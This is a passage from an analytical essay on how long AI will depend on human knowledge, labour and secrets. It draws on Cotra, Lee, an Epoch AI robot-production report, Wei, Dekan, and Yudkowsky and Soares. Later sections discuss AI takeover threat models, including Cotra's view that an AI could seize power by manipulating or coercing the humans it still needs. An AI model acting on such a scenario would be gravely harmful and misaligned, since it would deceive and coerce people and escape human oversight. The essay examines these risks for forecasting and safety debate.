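Small gaps in such knowledge could have large effects. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, 37% of chips work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about one chip in 23,000 works.

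Cotra replies that companies will already have used reinforcement learning to train AI systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. She also argues that future systems may be good enough at learning in general to manage without the staff. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

The first reply changes the thought experiment, since in Cotra's forecast the machines spend years in the factories before anyone leaves. The staff would teach them for a limited time, whether or not they wanted to. This depends on whether putting machines in the factories is profitable, and Lee asked whether people are what limits a chip factory's output, given that machines probably do most of the routine work already. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. She expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC, the Taiwanese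 company that makes most of the advanced ones, can produce.

Lee then suggested that the main obstacle to new factories in America might be the difficulty of transferring Taiwanese expertise. That would partly support Cotra, because a system that learned the expertise could work in any number of new factories, and companies would pay a lot for it. But the knowledge could still be hard to record, and there may be less incentive to record what the many suppliers further up the chain know. When the interviewer, Clara Collier, raised those suppliers, Cotra said she expected general-purpose robots to cover them, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training.

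If Cotra's second reply is right, the staff would be unnecessary even if nobody had recorded them. The Fogbank engineers did something similar on a small scale when they recovered a process that its original workers could not have explained. But they had only one material to recover, old samples to compare it with, and help from the rest of American industry. In a chip factory, a machine could get a clear measure of success by testing whether each chip works. But if only one chip in 23,000 worked, the machine would have almost no successes to learn from. It would need to measure the wafer after each step, and someone would first have to work out what to measure.

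### People as hands

The two forecasts differ mostly over robot hardware. Cotra recalled Lee saying on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Lee doubts that it will have enough cheap, durable and dexterous robots. So the two disagree much less about how long AI will need people's knowledge than about how long it will need people for physical work.

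Cotra therefore asked about a weaker milestone, in which AI directs people without special skills who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra asked whether a few thousand such people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee expects it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the leftover jobs are scattered across the world. A mine in Chile would need someone on site even if only 1% of the work required a person.

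The workers in this arrangement would still supply some knowledge. For example, a worker could report that a pump smells hot when the system's sensors have missed it, as the operators at Shaw's chemical company could have done. The workers' cameras would also record demonstrations for future robots, which might help to make later shifts unnecessary.

But a camera does not record touch. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who, as she understood him, argues that today's sensors cannot capture the signals that guide a human hand. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, just as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with radar and lidar. If Brooks is right, even years of recordings would leave out part of the skill, as the plant log did without a microphone.

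Cotra expects the change to be quick once it begins. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that by the early 2030s AI would probably be better than the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. Such systems could use human labour to build robots, and a year or two later might be able to do all the work of making more of themselves.

Denain and Rivière (2026) provide a check on that speed in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000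 robots a year.

They then assume that robots become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, so that money is hardly a constraint. They consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. This scenario has human engineers running the expansion and leaves out robots that build other robots, so it may understate what Cotra's AI systems could do. It also assumes a fairly simple robot, and very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, or more.

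How long the robots last matters as much as how many factories make them. Once production is steady, the number in use is yearly output multiplied by working life. Ten million robots a year that each last ten years give a workforce of 100 million, the bottom of the range Lee has in mind. If they lasted two years, there would be 20 million, and if each broke down for good after a week, about 190,000. This is why Lee focuses so much on repairs and expects companies to prefer simple fixed robots with a person nearby to carry parts and mend them.

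### Secrets

Factories have a reason to show machines what their staff know, but in other kinds of work people profit by keeping their knowledge to themselves. In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that this secrecy protects them better than skill does. His examples are matchmaking, selling expensive property that isn't advertised, and venture capital, where success depends on knowing the right people and hearing about trends early. He thinks AI will probably gain access to some private knowledge, but he sees no way for it to win where people closely guard the crucial facts.

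Secrecy would keep such facts out of training data, but not necessarily from a machine that takes part in the deal. If a buyer's AI agent negotiates for a house that was never on the market, the seller has to give it the price, and the negotiation shows what the seller will accept. An agent that works for a thousand buyers would receive details of more unadvertised houses than any human broker. If the seller uses an agent too, the machines may have the terms before either person does, so the new events in the stock-and-flow calculation may reach machines first.

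Secrets also leak through ordinary office tools. If five people share a secret and each has an independent 50% chance of putting it into an email or note that an AI system handles, there is a 97% chance that at least one system receives it. If each person's chance is only 10%, the combined chance is still 41%. The members' choices may not be independent, though, because a group could avoid these leaks by banning such tools altogether.

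When one AI system learns a secret, other systems don't automatically learn it. A matchmaker's AI assistant might know what 500 clients want in a partner, while a rival matchmaker and the rival's assistant know nothing about them. The protection Wei describes applies to anyone who shares the secret, so it gives people an advantage over machines only while no machine shares it.

Some circles may well keep relying on people. A seller may trust a broker she has known for 20 years and suspect that an AI company will read her messages, a reasonable worry after what happened to the recordings of Meta's staff. She could also come to trust AI systems more than brokers if her information proved safer with them. How long this kind of dependence lasts is therefore partly people's choice, and a more capable model would not end it by itself.

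Wei also expects people to keep paying for human athletes, artists and teachers because they are human. That may be a more lasting source of work than secrets, but it doesn't rely on people knowing anything that machines don't.

### People as a source of information

A more ambitious claim is that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would always need people, because it could never finish learning about them. Dekan, in *AI Needs Us?*, argues from this that it would not destroy humanity. He assumes that the AI wants to know as much as possible, and goes on roughly as follows:

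1. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. For a human life there may be no program much shorter than a full record of that life.
2. The only way to find out what some complicated systems will do is to let them run. Human society is probably one of them.
3. Tiny causes can have large effects. To predict a billiard ball's ninth collision, one has to allow for the gravity of a person standing by the table.
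4. A simulation detailed enough to overcome all this might itself be conscious, so switching it off would be a kind of killing.
5. An AI that destroyed humanity would therefore lose information that it could not get in any other way.

The first three steps may well be right that people can't be predicted perfectly. But the conclusion requires the AI to want this information more than anything else it could do with the same resources. One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would turn people into computers for calculating more digits of pi. Dekan replied that the AI would prefer to study more complex things, and that people are more complex than pi.

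But Kolmogorov complexity is highest for random noise, which no program can shorten. An AI that sought complexity in this sense would find more of it in radio static than in conversation. Dekan needs a measure that ranks people above both pi and noise, and it is hard to see why every superintelligence would adopt it.

An AI could also want information about people only because it was useful. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think a superintelligence would probably decide what to investigate by estimating how much the answer would help its other goals. It wouldn't need to enjoy finding out. They imagine an AI that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake and spends a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying recipes. When further improvements become negligible,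 it stops experimenting and makes the best one forever. People might continue to surprise such an AI, but at some point the surprises would no longer justify the resources needed to keep people around.

An AI would not need all eight billion people either. With a random sample of about 10,000, it could estimate the share of people who would answer yes to a question, and the estimate would be within one percentage point of the true share 19 times out of 20. Dekan's best answer is that rare events matter, such as unexpected inventions, and a small sample would miss most of them. But an AI interested in inventions could presumably build systems that are better at inventing than people are.

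Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar reply in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* They argue that an AI with almost any set of values could create minds that interest it more than human ones do. They also argue that an AI that did value people as objects of study or as relics might treat them horribly. It could store their brains or a digital record of how their atoms were arranged, or occasionally run copies of them under controlled conditions. Similarly, governments still keep smallpox virus in two laboratories, partly for research, decades after eradicating the disease.

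This is a good reply to the claim that usefulness would protect people, but it does not by itself show that an AI would destroy them. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares list two central points: people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. They need both points, because an AI that cared a little might keep inefficient people around even if doing so slightly hindered its other aims.

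That second point is disputed. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, notes that AI safety advocates disagree about whether an AI takeover would lead to human extinction. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves open how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

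Until AI is self-sufficient, its need for people gives them a different kind of protection. As Cotra points out, an AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run the power stations would also destroy itself. But she thinks AI might be able to take over while it still relied on human labour, by manipulating or coercing the people it needed. So she thinks the number of people it needs is important. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to keep a whole society going, while one that needed only a few hundred might find willing helpers.

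### What would change an estimate

Several things that one can observe over the next few years bear on these forecasts:

| What to watch | Sign of a shorter dependence | Sign of a longer one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' time spent teaching a model one established subject | It falls while the model's results on fresh cases keep improving | It stays level, or results stop improving while errors remain |
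| New events in a workplace | Machines usually record them before anyone reports them | Staff still have to report most of them |
| Reasons why people step in | Mostly to give permission | Mostly to supply a fact or correct a judgement |
| Private deals | Both sides let AI agents negotiate | Clients insist on dealing with people |
| Humanoid robots | Buyers put them to productive work, and repairs get cheaper | Most still go to research and marketing |
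| People needed to make and run AI systems | The number falls quickly | It hardly changes as output grows |

Cotra and Lee agree about most of the physical signs but differ on how much sales of humanoid robots matter. If robots improved quickly but companies bought few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were keeping an essential role beside specialised machines. Cotra would count any automation of the chain that produces AI as a sign that the dependence was shrinking, whatever shape the robots had. She wants someone to map that chain and track how many people it needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. She would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next couple of years. She treats radically new technology, such as microscopic machines that a superintelligence might invent, as a separate route that could arrive without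 these signs appearing first.

A company could estimate its dependence with a small version of Lee's thought experiment. For two weeks each year, its experts would stay on site for safety but answer no questions from the machines or their operators. The company would record every stoppage, identify the missing fact that would have prevented it, and note whether that fact was more than a year old.

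Imagine that the first trial reveals 60 missing facts. A year later the company repeats it under the same conditions, and 25 of those facts are still missing, along with 15 that arose in between. If the same pattern continued, machines would learn 35 out of every 60 missing facts each year while 15 new ones took their place. The number would settle where these balance, at

$$\frac{15}{1-25/60}\approx26.$$

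On these figures, the company would still be relying on the experts for about 26 facts, even though the fall from 60 to 40 in the first year might suggest that they will have nothing left to add in two more years. Most of the facts missing in any given year would be less than a year old.
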